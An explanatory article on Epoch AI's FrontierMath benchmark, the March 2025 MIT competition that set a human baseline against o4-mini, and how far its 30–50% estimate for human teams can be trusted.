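# Epoch AI's human baseline on FrontierMath and the claims of superhuman AI mathematics

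## FrontierMath and the first comparisons with mathematicians, November 2024 to March 2025

FrontierMath is a benchmark for comparing AI models, made up of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. The research organisation Epoch AI released it in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Within three months OpenAI was reporting scores of 25% and 32%, and people began to ask how a good mathematician would score. No group of mathematicians had been tested on the problems until Epoch tested one at the end of March 2025. Both sides of the argument over whether AI has overtaken human mathematicians have since used the result.

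The scores from those months are now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by August 2026 a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI. But the argument over superhuman AI mathematics began with these scores, and it is hard to understand without knowing how FrontierMath works.

### The problems and the test

Expert mathematicians write and vet the problems, which cover most branches of modern mathematics. According to Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. That page describes the version Epoch corrected in 2026 after finding many errors. More than 60 mathematicians worked on the original set. They included professors, Fields medalists and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school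 students, according to Epoch's announcement, quoted in the essay *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*. Epoch keeps all but a few of the problems private so that models cannot train on them.

Every problem asks for an answer a computer can check, most often an integer, sometimes a symbolic expression or a matrix. Testing is cheap and objective because nobody has to grade a proof, but a model could get credit for a lucky guess. To prevent this, the answers tend to be very large integers or complicated exact real numbers. (One public problem, in a version with a misprint, had the answer 281,718,171,540.) Blind guessing therefore scores about 0%, as Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) points out.

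Educated guessing is harder to rule out. Buzzard (2025), a mathematician writing in the chat forum of the proof assistant Lean, passed on a remark by his colleague Daniel Litt that guessing a number can be much easier than proving the guess correct. For example, one of the public problems asks for the number of points on a certain curve over a finite field, and the Weil conjectures (since proved) largely determine the form of such a count. A reader on the discussion forum LessWrong noticed that someone who skips part of the calculation has a decent chance of arriving at 5¹⁸ ± 6·5⁹ + 1, which leaves only the sign to get right. A contributor to the benchmark said that its problems vary greatly in how easily they can be guessed.

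Epoch sorts the main set into three tiers. Tier 1 is roughly olympiad or undergraduate level; Tier 2 is graduate level, like qualifying exam problems; and Tier 3 is early research. In the November 2024 version, the tiers made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the problems. By February 2025 the shares were 20%, 40% and 40%, as Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* explains. The word "research" overstates the level of Tier 3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the hardest problems in the first three tiers as exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student and keeps "research-level" for Tier 4, which Epoch added in mid-2025.

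To test a model, Epoch runs it inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and collects its answer. The model can reason and run Python code within a limit on tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Each code run stops after 30 seconds and carries nothing over to the next. The model then submits one answer, written as a short Python function that returns the value, and earns a point only if the answer is correct. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives a limit of one million tokens per problem, with a forced submission once the model reaches 660,000, but the limit was 100,000 until Epoch raised it in November 2025.

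A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it reflects. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. Suppose a model takes a ten-problem test twice, and solves problems 1, 2 and 3 the first time and 2, 3 and 4 the second. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@2 is 40%. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems 32 times in 2025, pass@1 was 29% and pass@32 was 46%. Pass@N is a generous measure because someone with the answer key has to identify which of the N attempts was right. In a majority vote, the model answers many times and submits its most common answer, so no key is needed to choose it.

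### OpenAI's money and OpenAI's access

OpenAI paid for the benchmark, on terms described in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the statements and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch can test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to another company. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported in 2026 that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions.

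Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Under the agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that most contributors had understood the questions and answers would stay fully private. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* also acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access "has diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models."

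Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said at the time that he believed OpenAI had reported its results accurately, but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" before testing the model on the holdout set, The Decoder reported. The best evidence on whether the access inflated OpenAI's scores came much later and concerns a different model. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, a difference that Epoch AI found not to be statistically significant. On Tier 4 the model did better on the held-out problems. These results are mildly reassuring, but the smaller Tier 1–3 group had only 53 problems, so a modest advantage would be hard to tell from luck.

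### From 2% to 25%, and two scores for one model

When FrontierMath was released, none of the models Epoch tested, including o1-preview, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 2%. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25%. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, said this came from "aggressive test-time compute" settings, meaning the model did a great deal of computation on each problem. *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana, quotes him.

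The chart in the announcement had two bars for o3. The LessWrong post *o3* read the lower one as about 7% and took it for the score on a single attempt. OpenAI had not explained the higher one, and the post guessed that it was a majority vote over something like 128 answers. The post first described the problems as really hard, then added a correction saying that most were easier than that, after its author learned how the problems were divided among difficulty tiers. The mistake was easy to make because the Fields medalists quoted at FrontierMath's launch were describing research-level problems when they called them "extremely challenging", while a quarter of the set was at olympiad or undergraduate level.

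On 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that a smaller model, o3-mini, solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt, including over 28% of Tier 3, using its high reasoning setting and a Python tool. OpenAI called the numbers provisional. Epoch ran o3-mini on the same setting and again got a lower score, 11%.

| Date | Model | Tested by | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of those tested | Epoch | under 2% | Preliminary evaluation |
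| December 2024 | o3, before release | OpenAI | 25% | Heavy computation; lower bar at about 7% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | over 32% | Python tool, first attempt |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | Epoch | 11% | Epoch's scaffold |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | Epoch | about 10% | Epoch's scaffold |

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computation, or the 180 problems in the November 2024 version instead of the 290 private problems from February 2025 that Epoch used. The newer set has a larger share of Tier 3 problems, but that accounts for only about one of the twenty-one points between the two scores. A model that solves 32% of the older set and 28% of its Tier 3 problems must solve about 33% of the rest. The ratio of Tier 1 to Tier 2 problems is the same in both versions, so raising Tier 3 from 25% to 40% of the total would lower the score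 only to about 31%. The new problems might also have been harder than old ones in the same tier. If they were not, most of the gap came from how OpenAI ran the model, which the public could not reproduce.

### The claim about graduate students

Not long after the o3 announcement, a LessWrong user asked why AI seemed superhuman on benchmarks yet was close to useless for real research. The user offered two claims as evidence: that o3 scored higher on FrontierMath than the top graduate students, which no measurement supported, and that no AI could write a paper that reviewers would give anything but the lowest score. The user acknowledged that either claim might be false and asked for corrections.

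Several replies were about how much time people would get. One commenter thought that people who are good at competition mathematics would probably beat o3 if they had eight hours per problem. Another argued that human performance compounds with more hours in a way that o3's does not, so o3 might beat people under short time limits but lose to people who spend a day or two on each problem. If that is right, the claim "higher than graduate students" is neither true nor false unless it specifies a time limit.

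Others asked which graduate students o3 was being compared with. The commenter who raised compounding had once tried five questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, and got four right, far above the rate its designers gave for PhD students. He suspected that benchmark designers recruit mediocre students and report their scores as the level of experts. A third commenter bet that o3 would outscore the best researchers among the students but lose to the best contest solvers. He reasoned that about a quarter of FrontierMath resembled hard olympiad problems and that o3 was probably solving mostly those. He estimated that o3 was in roughly the top 1% of American mathematics graduate students.

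Some of the problems also depend on knowing a particular theorem. The reader who had worked through the Weil conjectures problem said that many graduate students would know at once what to do, while plenty of mathematicians in other fields would not know the theorem. On such a problem, a model has an advantage over any one person because it was trained on far more of the literature, and that advantage has little to do with reasoning.

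These were all guesses, including the precise-sounding 1%. But they showed that anyone measuring human performance would have to decide who takes the test, how long they get and how much specialist knowledge they should have.

### What would 60% mean?

In March 2025 David Matolcsi, a former IMO silver medalist from Hungary, raised a more basic objection on LessWrong. When o3's 25% score came out, he had asked Glazer how to interpret it, and Glazer expected the model to "crush the IMO". Three months later o3-mini was publicly available with a FrontierMath score that looked similar, but as far as Matolcsi knew, o3-mini could not solve a single recent IMO problem.

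He had tried o3-mini on KöMaL, a monthly Hungarian competition for school students, and judged it about as good as the country's best eighth-grader. One problem it never solved was whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive integers so that it lands on each exactly once and its jump lengths also take each positive integer value exactly once. The answer is yes, but o3-mini kept getting even that part wrong. Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader had solved the problem in December. A FrontierMath contributor replied that the problem was easy and could be solved by a standard method, which to him showed how badly people predict which problems will be hard for a model.

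Matolcsi's explanation was the answer format. He had helped to select problems for contests with numerical answers, and had found it surprisingly difficult to write creative ones. In such contests the main idea is usually obvious to anyone who has practised enough, and the work lies in calculating correctly. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems had ended up the same way despite their authors' efforts. OpenAI's own figures gave him some support: 28% on Tier 3 is barely below 32% overall, which is odd if the tiers track how hard a problem is for a model. (Epoch's runs of o3-mini on its medium setting did show a much higher rate on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3.)

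So he could not say what a future score of 60% would mean. The model might have moved from eighth-grade to ninth-grade level at proofs. Or o3-mini might already have solved the unexpectedly simple problems, so that the next thirty points would require close to a researcher's ability. Outsiders could not check which was right because the problems were private. Even the public ones had received little scrutiny. Matolcsi found a faulty definition in the first example problem four months after its publication, and apparently nobody had reported it. The problem's author agreed that the formula was wrong but thought "nonsense" was too strong a word for the problem.

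The models really were weak at proofs at the time. Later that month researchers gave the new USA Mathematical Olympiad problems to six leading models, including o3-mini, and expert graders awarded none of them more than 5%. But an experimental OpenAI model later solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO with written proofs, according to the company announcement that Willison quotes on his weblog. Matolcsi's question about how to read a score still applies to models that are better at proofs.

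Glazer replied in the comments. He confirmed that Epoch had measured 11% for o3-mini, and said he was fairly sure that no publicly accessible way of using the model would reach OpenAI's figure, let alone do very well at the IMO. He did have the reasoning from the high-scoring run, which was extremely long. In it the model argued with itself and did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors, backtracking until it found a path it was confident in. This surprised Matolcsi, who had seen the public version go in circles and had doubted that more time would help. He added a note to his post saying so, but held to his main point that he could not tell how capable a model scoring 32% on a hidden test should be.

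Glazer conceded that he was no longer sure keeping the problems private was worth the work of explaining them indirectly. He raised the idea of releasing thirty new problems at a time, testing every model on them immediately, and then publishing everything. For FrontierMath itself, he promised two things that would not expose the problems. Epoch would publish the problem authors' comments on the model's reasoning, and at the end of the month it would hold a competition "to establish a sort of human baseline."

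## The competition of 30 March 2025 and its results

Epoch held the competition at MIT on 30 March 2025, and about forty people took part. The call for participants, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, promised "rigorous human performance baselines" for the benchmark. The money came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, not from OpenAI. (People often confuse this event with a meeting of mathematicians in Berkeley that May.)

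### The teams and the rules

People who signed up were eligible only if they had demonstrated exceptional mathematical ability, for example with a PhD or, for undergraduates, a very strong competition record. One of the undergraduates had won a gold medal at the 2024 IMO and come 34th in that year's Putnam, the main university contest in North America, according to *Linus Tang Resume* (2025). So "human" in this baseline means something close to the best students in the United States, working alongside specialists.

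Epoch divided the participants into eight teams of four or five. Most teams had about as many undergraduates as subject experts. Participants counted as experts in a field if they had listed it as their preferred area and either had a graduate degree in it or were working on a PhD in it. No team had an expert in every field on the test.

The teams had four and a half hours, from 12:30 to 5 pm, for 23 problems. They could use their laptops to search the internet and write code in any language, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. Epoch AI ran o4-mini, the OpenAI model it chose for the comparison, with Python but without web search. The teams' conditions were more generous in that respect, and Epoch AI expects search to help on FrontierMath because some problems require adapting obscure results.

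Every participant was guaranteed $150. Epoch AI lists prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 for the top three teams. These add up to $2,200, far less than the $10,000 the call had advertised, so each member of a winning team most likely received the full amount. That would bring the total to between $8,800 and $11,000, depending on the size of the teams. If a team of five had split the third prize, each member would have received $80, less than the $150 paid to participants without a prize.

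### Choosing problems that people could attempt

Epoch chose FrontierMath problems that needed less background knowledge or suited the participants, because it was more interested in comparing how well people and models reason. A random selection would mostly have shown that a language model was trained on more mathematics than any five people have read.

Seven of the problems were "general", meaning a bright undergraduate could understand and attempt them. The other sixteen were "advanced", and Epoch matched them to the participants' expertise in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. By FrontierMath's ratings, four of the general problems were Tier 1, three were Tier 2, and all sixteen advanced problems were Tier 3. Tang, who took the test, describes the set as ranging from undergraduate to early graduate level.

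Epoch dropped an eighth general problem because one of the participants, whom it did not name, had written it. Some overlap between participants and problem writers was likely because strong contest solvers also write good contest problems. Tang, for instance, had written ten of the benchmark's problems, six of which Epoch rated at olympiad or Putnam difficulty.

Epoch acknowledged that choosing problems this way favoured the human teams. The choice is reasonable for comparing reasoning, but the scores come from 23 problems selected for a particular group of people. A random draw of FrontierMath problems from the same fields and tiers would probably have produced a lower human score.

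### Points and percentages

Teams earned one point for each general problem they answered correctly and two for each advanced problem. They also earned a bonus point for each domain in which they got at least one answer right, with the general problems counting as one domain and the four advanced fields as the others. The maximum score was 44, with 7 points from the general problems, 32 from the advanced ones and 5 from bonuses.

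Epoch designed the system this way to get answers from a range of fields, since otherwise the teams might have worked only on the general problems. But the comparison with AI counts every problem equally, regardless of points. A team that solved five general problems would earn six points, as would a team that solved one problem in topology and one in number theory. In the comparison with AI, the first team would score 22% and the second 9%.

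A team that wanted to win therefore had a reason to attempt hard problems. Its first correct answer in an advanced field earned three points, as many as three more general problems would earn once it had the general bonus. A team that spent its time on hard problems probably solved fewer problems than it could have, so its percentage understates its ability. This tradeoff did not affect the model, because Epoch runs it on each problem separately and time spent on one problem does not reduce the time available for the next.

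The effect may have been small, because teams could divide the work, giving the general problems to undergraduates and the advanced ones to experts. A topologist with no chance at a number theory problem also lost little by working only on topology. Still, the bias works against the human teams, which matters when the gap between the two scores is small.

### Results

Epoch ran o4-mini on the same problems at its medium reasoning setting. According to Epoch, o4-mini was the best system on FrontierMath at the time.

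| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Range for most teams | 3 to 6 | 13–26% |
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 5 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 22% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 8 | 35% |

The model beat the average team but not the best teams, which solved six problems. Every problem the model solved was also solved by at least one team. Fifteen of the 23 problems were solved by neither the model nor any of the eight teams.

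The teams mostly solved the same problems. The eight teams averaged 19%, or 35 correct answers in total, but these covered only eight different problems, so on average four or five teams solved each one. If the correct answers had been scattered at random over the 23 problems, the teams would together have solved about 19 different problems. The test seems to have consisted of a few problems that a strong team had a fair chance of solving in an afternoon, and many that were out of reach.

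Epoch also looked at the eight problems it rated as needing undergraduate background or less. The model and the average team each solved about half of these, and the eight teams together solved six (75%). Of the fifteen problems that needed more background, the model solved one and the teams together solved two. Nearly all of the average team's 4.4 solved problems came from the first eight, so the comparison with the model depends largely on those. Epoch preferred not to rely on this subset because it was small and because the points system had pushed teams towards the other problems.

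These figures also give a rough limit on how much the points system could have lowered the teams' scores. If every team had concentrated on the low-background problems and solved all six that at least one team solved, the average would have risen from 4.4 problems to a little over 6, or about 28% of the total. The average team would then have beaten the model, though this is an extreme case.

In evaluations that Epoch called preliminary, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as o4-mini. OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath's problems and solutions, and Google did not. If that access had helped o4-mini on the competition problems, it would probably have solved something that Gemini could not. The results show no sign of such an advantage, though five problems are too few to rule it out. The match is less useful as confirmation of the 22% score, because both models probably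 found the same problems easy, and a different selection might have moved both scores together.

### How much of the gap could be luck

The model led the average team by about 0.6 of a problem. Each problem is worth 4.3 percentage points, so with one fewer correct answer the model would have scored 17%, below the average team.

A confidence interval indicates roughly how far a score like this could move by chance. The textbook method takes the observed share and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For 5 out of 23, that gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 39%. But the method relies on an approximation that works well only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks for which they knew the model's true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.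 The paper names FrontierMath among the specialised benchmarks small enough for this to matter, especially when people break the results down by subject.

For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which holds up better on small samples. If p is the observed share, n the number of problems and z = 1.96, the ends of the Wilson interval are

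(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 5/23 and n = 23, this comes to (0.301 ± 0.188) / 1.167, or about 10% to 42%. The Bayesian version, which assumes at the start that every accuracy is equally likely, gives almost the same range.

If the 23 problems were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the model's success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%. Every human figure in the table lies inside that range, including the 35% for all the teams together. But Epoch chose the problems by hand, so the interval can't be used to estimate how the model would do on FrontierMath as a whole.

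The interval somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty about who did better. The teams and the model attempted the same problems, so an unusually easy or hard selection would have tended to raise or lower both scores. But the model's results also vary from run to run, which affects only its own score. o4-mini scored 19% on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 in Epoch AI's standard evaluation, but Epoch later found that it solved 33% of them at least once over twenty runs, so it evidently solves many problems only some of the time. The 22% comes from one attempt at each problem, and another run could easily have produced four correct answers or six. The team average is less affected by this kind of variation because it combines eight separate attempts.

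More problems would have made the scores more precise. In *SOOHAK*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) later measured a human baseline for a different mathematics benchmark with 25 people in five teams, again mixing olympiad medallists, undergraduates and researchers. Together, the teams solved 50.6% of the 79 problems, which is not comparable with Epoch's 35% because the problems were different. A model that scored 22% on 79 problems would have a Wilson interval of roughly 14% to 32%. That is a little over half as wide as the interval for Epoch's competition, but still too wide to separate 22% from 19%.

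### What Epoch concluded

Epoch AI wrote near the top of its report that o4-mini "outperformed the average human team" but did worse than all the teams combined. Further down, it described the model's score as "roughly on par" with the teams' after accounting for the sample size. The second description fits the numbers better. The model led the average team by less than one problem, and the prizes rewarded something other than the number of problems solved, so the lead is not good evidence that the model was better.

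Epoch concluded that AI systems "aren't yet unambiguously superhuman" on FrontierMath, though they probably soon would be. This conclusion depends on comparing reasoning. In a footnote, Epoch said that for those less interested in that comparison, AI was very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark, where breadth of knowledge counts for much more. The competition did not test that claim, because Epoch had chosen problems that reduced the models' advantage in knowledge. Epoch put the most informative human baseline for the whole benchmark at 30–50%, well above the 19% that the average team scored.

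## How Epoch reached 30–50%, and how far its caveats reach

The average team solved 19% of the competition problems, and the eight teams together solved 35%. Epoch got from these figures to 30–50% in two steps. It first asked which figure better represents a capable human team, then adjusted both figures because the competition's mix of difficulty differed from the full benchmark's. The first step is reasonable, but the second depends heavily on three problems and failed the one check Epoch ran on it.

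### Two ways to count the human score

Epoch AI considers the team average a bit too low. Ideally every team would have had an expert in each of the four advanced fields, but none of the eight did. A team without a topologist probably missed the topology problems for reasons that had little to do with its members' reasoning ability.

The any-team score removes this handicap, since a topology problem counts as solved if any team with a topologist solved it. But it also gives people several attempts. If all eight teams had the background for a problem, the any-team score amounts to pass@8, while o4-mini had a single attempt. If only two teams had the right expert, it is closer to pass@2. The advantage varies by problem, so there is no simple way to subtract it.

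The score also depends on how many teams Epoch happened to invite. Eight more teams could have raised it but not lowered it. A fairer comparison would have given the model eight attempts as well. Epoch didn't report that comparison, but o4-mini's score on the private problems rose from 19% to 33% over twenty runs, which shows that extra attempts help the model a lot too.

Epoch put human performance on the competition between the two figures, at around 20–30%. The model's 22% is near the bottom of that range.

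### Adjusting for difficulty

Tier 3 problems made up 70% of the competition but 40% of FrontierMath. To correct for this, Epoch calculated the share of problems solved in each tier and weighted each tier by its share of the full benchmark.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Share of the competition | 17% | 13% | 70% |
| Share of the full benchmark | 20% | 40% | 40% |
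| Value of one solved problem after reweighting | 5 points | 13.3 points | 2.5 points |

If someone solves a problems in Tier 1, b in Tier 2 and c in Tier 3, the reweighted estimate in percent is

20 × a/4 + 40 × b/3 + 40 × c/16.

After reweighting, the average team scores about 30% and the eight teams together score 52%, which is evidently where Epoch's 30–50% comes from. Epoch had cut the top of the range for the competition scores from 35% to 30% because the any-team score was too optimistic, but it cut the top of the reweighted range only from 52% to 50%. Cutting the reweighted range in the same proportion as the first would give roughly 31–45%.

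The bigger issue is that three Tier 2 problems represent 40% of the benchmark. Solving one more or one fewer of them changes the estimate by 13 points, more than five Tier 3 problems would.

Epoch could check the method on o4-mini, because it had already run the model on the full benchmark. Reweighting the model's competition results gives about 37%, but its measured score was 19%. Epoch wrote that it was not sure the adjustment was "really any good", and suggested that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems might have been easier than others in the same tiers. That would make sense, since Epoch had picked problems that needed less background.

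### What the percentages imply about each tier

Epoch's article gives no count of solved problems by tier, but the rounded percentages are enough to infer one. The model solved five problems. Of all the ways to divide five problems among the tiers, only one gives 37%: one in Tier 1, two in Tier 2 and two in Tier 3, for 36.7%. The teams together solved eight, and four, two and two gives 51.7%. (None in Tier 1, three in Tier 2 and five in Tier 3 would give 52.5%, but the teams solved every problem the model did, so they must have solved at least one in Tier 1.)

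| | Tier 1 (of 4) | Tier 2 (of 3) | Tier 3 (of 16) | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, inferred | 1 | 2 | 2 | 36.7% |
| At least one team, inferred | 4 | 2 | 2 | 51.7% |

If this is right, o4-mini solved the same two Tier 3 problems as all eight teams combined, and the same goes for Tier 2. The difference between o4-mini's 22% and the teams' combined 35% would then come from three Tier 1 problems, the easiest kind in the benchmark. In a single attempt, the model would have solved four of the nineteen harder problems, as many as about forty people solved in an afternoon.

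Epoch's footnote on the eight problems with low background requirements allows a partial check of the inferred counts. The teams together solved six of those problems and the model solved about half, or four, which puts the teams ahead by two. The inferred counts put them ahead by three, all in Tier 1, so one of those three problems must have had a background rating above undergraduate level. That is a little odd for a Tier 1 problem, but possible, because the tiers reflect overall difficulty and background is rated separately. The counts remain an inference, but they fit everything Epoch reported.

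The failed check may have another explanation. The model got 26.7 of its 36.7 points from two Tier 2 problems. If it had solved only one of them, it would have scored 23%, close to its measured 19%. A model that can solve a quarter of all Tier 2 problems will solve at least two of three chosen at random about one time in six, so chance could explain the result even if the selected problems weren't unusually easy.

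If the model was lucky, its 37% is wrong but the human figures may be right, whereas if the problems were easy, the human figures are too high as well. Scaling them down by the same factor as the model's score, which fell from 37% to 19%, would turn 30% and 52% into about 15% and 27%. This is not a better estimate, because there is no particular reason the factor should be the same for people. But it shows that the method's known error is as large as the gap between Epoch's range and the teams' actual scores.

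### Which humans the range describes

The reweighting corrects only for difficulty. FrontierMath covers fields from number theory to differential geometry, while the advanced problems in the competition came from four fields that Epoch had matched to the participants. Epoch AI notes that most participants belonged to the Boston mathematical community, which has few specialists in analysis. Applying the result to the whole benchmark means imagining teams as well prepared for every other field as these teams were for their own.

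This resolves an apparent contradiction in Epoch's article, which put the human baseline for the full benchmark well above o4-mini's score but said in a footnote that AI is very likely already superhuman there if breadth of knowledge counts. The two claims can both be true if they refer to different people. The 30–50% range describes a team with whatever expertise a problem requires, while the footnote makes sense for a real person or a team of five, who would know little about most of the fields. Neither claim was tested, and quoting 30–50% as what mathematicians score on FrontierMath treats an estimate for a hypothetical team as a measured result.

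### Can the test separate reasoning from knowledge?

Epoch chose low-background problems so that the model's broad knowledge would matter less. Later in 2025, it published evidence that such problems are also easier for models. Problem writers had rated each FrontierMath problem from 1 to 5 on how much background knowledge, precise execution and creativity it required. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a study that Google commissioned, compared these ratings with the results of a Google model that scored 29% on Tiers 1–3.

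| What the problem demands | Correlation with the model's success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Background | −0.22 | below 0.00001 |
| Precision | −0.24 | below 0.00001 |
| Creativity | −0.09 | 0.07 |

The model in the table did worse on problems that required more background, as did most models Epoch had evaluated. The correlations are weak, and that model was not o4-mini, but o4-mini's competition results fit the pattern. Four of the five problems it solved were among the eight that needed the least background. So the selection probably helped both sides. It presumably helped people more, since nobody on a team could have read as widely as o4-mini, but we can't tell from the competition how much more.

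The low figure for creativity could mean that models are nearly as good at problems that demand a new idea as at those that don't, or that they can solve such problems without the new idea. Epoch AI favours the second explanation, arguing that the more of the literature someone knows, the less they have to invent, and that the technique a problem needs has often been published even when the problem's author doesn't realise it.

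Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which the model's developer xAI paid for, has an example from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest designed to require little background. In one of the harder problems, a player wins by choosing a set that turns a network of cities and roads into a Gabriel graph. Probably none of the contestants had heard of Gabriel graphs. Grok 4 used its knowledge of them to get further than earlier models, although its proof had a gap.

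Calculation can also replace ideas. Another problem in the same evaluation was to find the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite edges. The reference solution solves a simpler question about triangles, then extends the result to rectangles and finally to the hexagon. Grok 4 set up coordinates and worked through a quadruple integral. This is a valid way to get the answer, and it would earn the same point on FrontierMath. A team and a model with equal scores may therefore have used quite different abilities, even on problems chosen to test reasoning.

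Some evidence points the other way. Dan Romik, one of the mathematicians who tried the Google model, had written a problem that he thought required creative leaps, and he was amazed when o3-mini solved it. The newer Google model failed on the same problem.

### Time

o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Participants who answered Epoch AI's survey after the competition had spent 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem. That figure says little about a typical problem, since people tend to spend longer on the ones they like.

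Under the rules, each team had four or five people and four and a half hours, or 18 to 22.5 person-hours for 23 problems. That is 47 to 59 minutes of one person's time per problem, with no allowance for discussion, while a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. The teams could skip problems, and the scoring system encouraged them to choose carefully, but they could not have given most of the test a serious attempt.

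Epoch thought it very possible that people would do substantially better with more time. It cited research on machine-learning tasks in which AI performance levelled off after a while but human performance kept rising. That research supports what LessWrong commenters had guessed about o3 a few months earlier, but it involves a different kind of work. Programming experiments give feedback along the way, while someone stuck on a FrontierMath problem may stay stuck. No one has rerun the competition with two days per problem, so the size of the effect is unknown.

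The model was also limited to a medium reasoning setting and to Epoch's cap at the time of 100,000 tokens per problem. OpenAI's score for o3-mini was much higher than Epoch's, probably in part because OpenAI used more computation, so looser limits would probably have raised o4-mini's score as well as the teams'. The machine-learning research suggests that people would have gained more than the model, so the limits are the best argument that the baseline is too low.

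### Guessing

A correct answer earns full credit however the solver found it. When Epoch published the baseline, it said that it did not yet know whether models were just guessing, and promised to say more. It then asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 raw reasoning records that OpenAI had shared from o3-mini's attempts at FrontierMath problems. Fedotov (2025) summarises their findings in *Paperwatch 11.06.2025*.

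The mathematicians did not think the model had memorised solutions. It generally understood the problem and recalled the right theorems, and it was quick to try things out with a short calculation or some code. But it sometimes treated its own conjectures as proved or got formulas wrong. Epoch described it overall as an "erudite vibes-based reasoner" that lacked the creativity and formality of a professional. Fedotov was less bothered by the unproved conjectures, because many mathematicians also draft arguments with gaps and fill them in later. FrontierMath, however, does not require the gaps to be filled.

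An example is the Google model's work on a variant of one of FrontierMath's public problems, about a procedure for sorting a list with a stack. A 2020 paper contains a formula that makes the rest of the problem easy. Sometimes the model recalled the formula, though it credited the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula instead, it succeeded only by calculating the first few cases and extrapolating. Epoch designs its problems to resist this strategy, but found that models can be very good at it.

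A more extreme result came from a 2024 IMO problem that asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters. The model gave the correct answer, 3, in four out of ten runs, each time with completely wrong reasoning. This is weaker evidence about FrontierMath than it looks, because the problem was public before the model's training ended, so the model may have remembered the answer, and because 3 is far easier to guess by luck than the enormous integers that FrontierMath uses. On one of the hardest FrontierMath problems the model solved, the problem's author said the model's approach was "identical to what I had in mind."

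Written proofs show the gap more clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved the same five competition problems as o4-mini, slightly more than the average team. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which graded models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, gave it 25%, against under 5% for every other model. The Olympiad is a contest for school students, and several of the people at MIT would have done far better on it. This supports Matolcsi's argument, in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, that numerical answers and proofs test different skills. The teams could guess too, so the comparison was not unfair to them, but it measured something narrower than mathematical ability.

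### Comparison with published standards

Human baselines had a poor reputation before Epoch made this one. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human scores that language models had supposedly beaten on popular tests of reading and language understanding. On almost every task in one well-known collection, people had answered only a small part of the test that the models took, in the worst case 3%. Some baselines combined several people's answers by majority vote, and others averaged individual scores. Workers on one baseline earned $3.60 an hour, and many baselines were published without saying who the workers were.

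Epoch did better on most of these points. The model and the teams attempted the same 23 problems. Participants who won no prize received $150, or about $33 an hour for the competition itself, which is above the highest rate that Declerck and colleagues list. Epoch gave both the average and the combined score and explained the weakness of each. But the first fault recurs when the 30–50% range is compared with a model's score on the full benchmark, because the range is extrapolated from 8% of the roughly 300 problems on which the model is measured.

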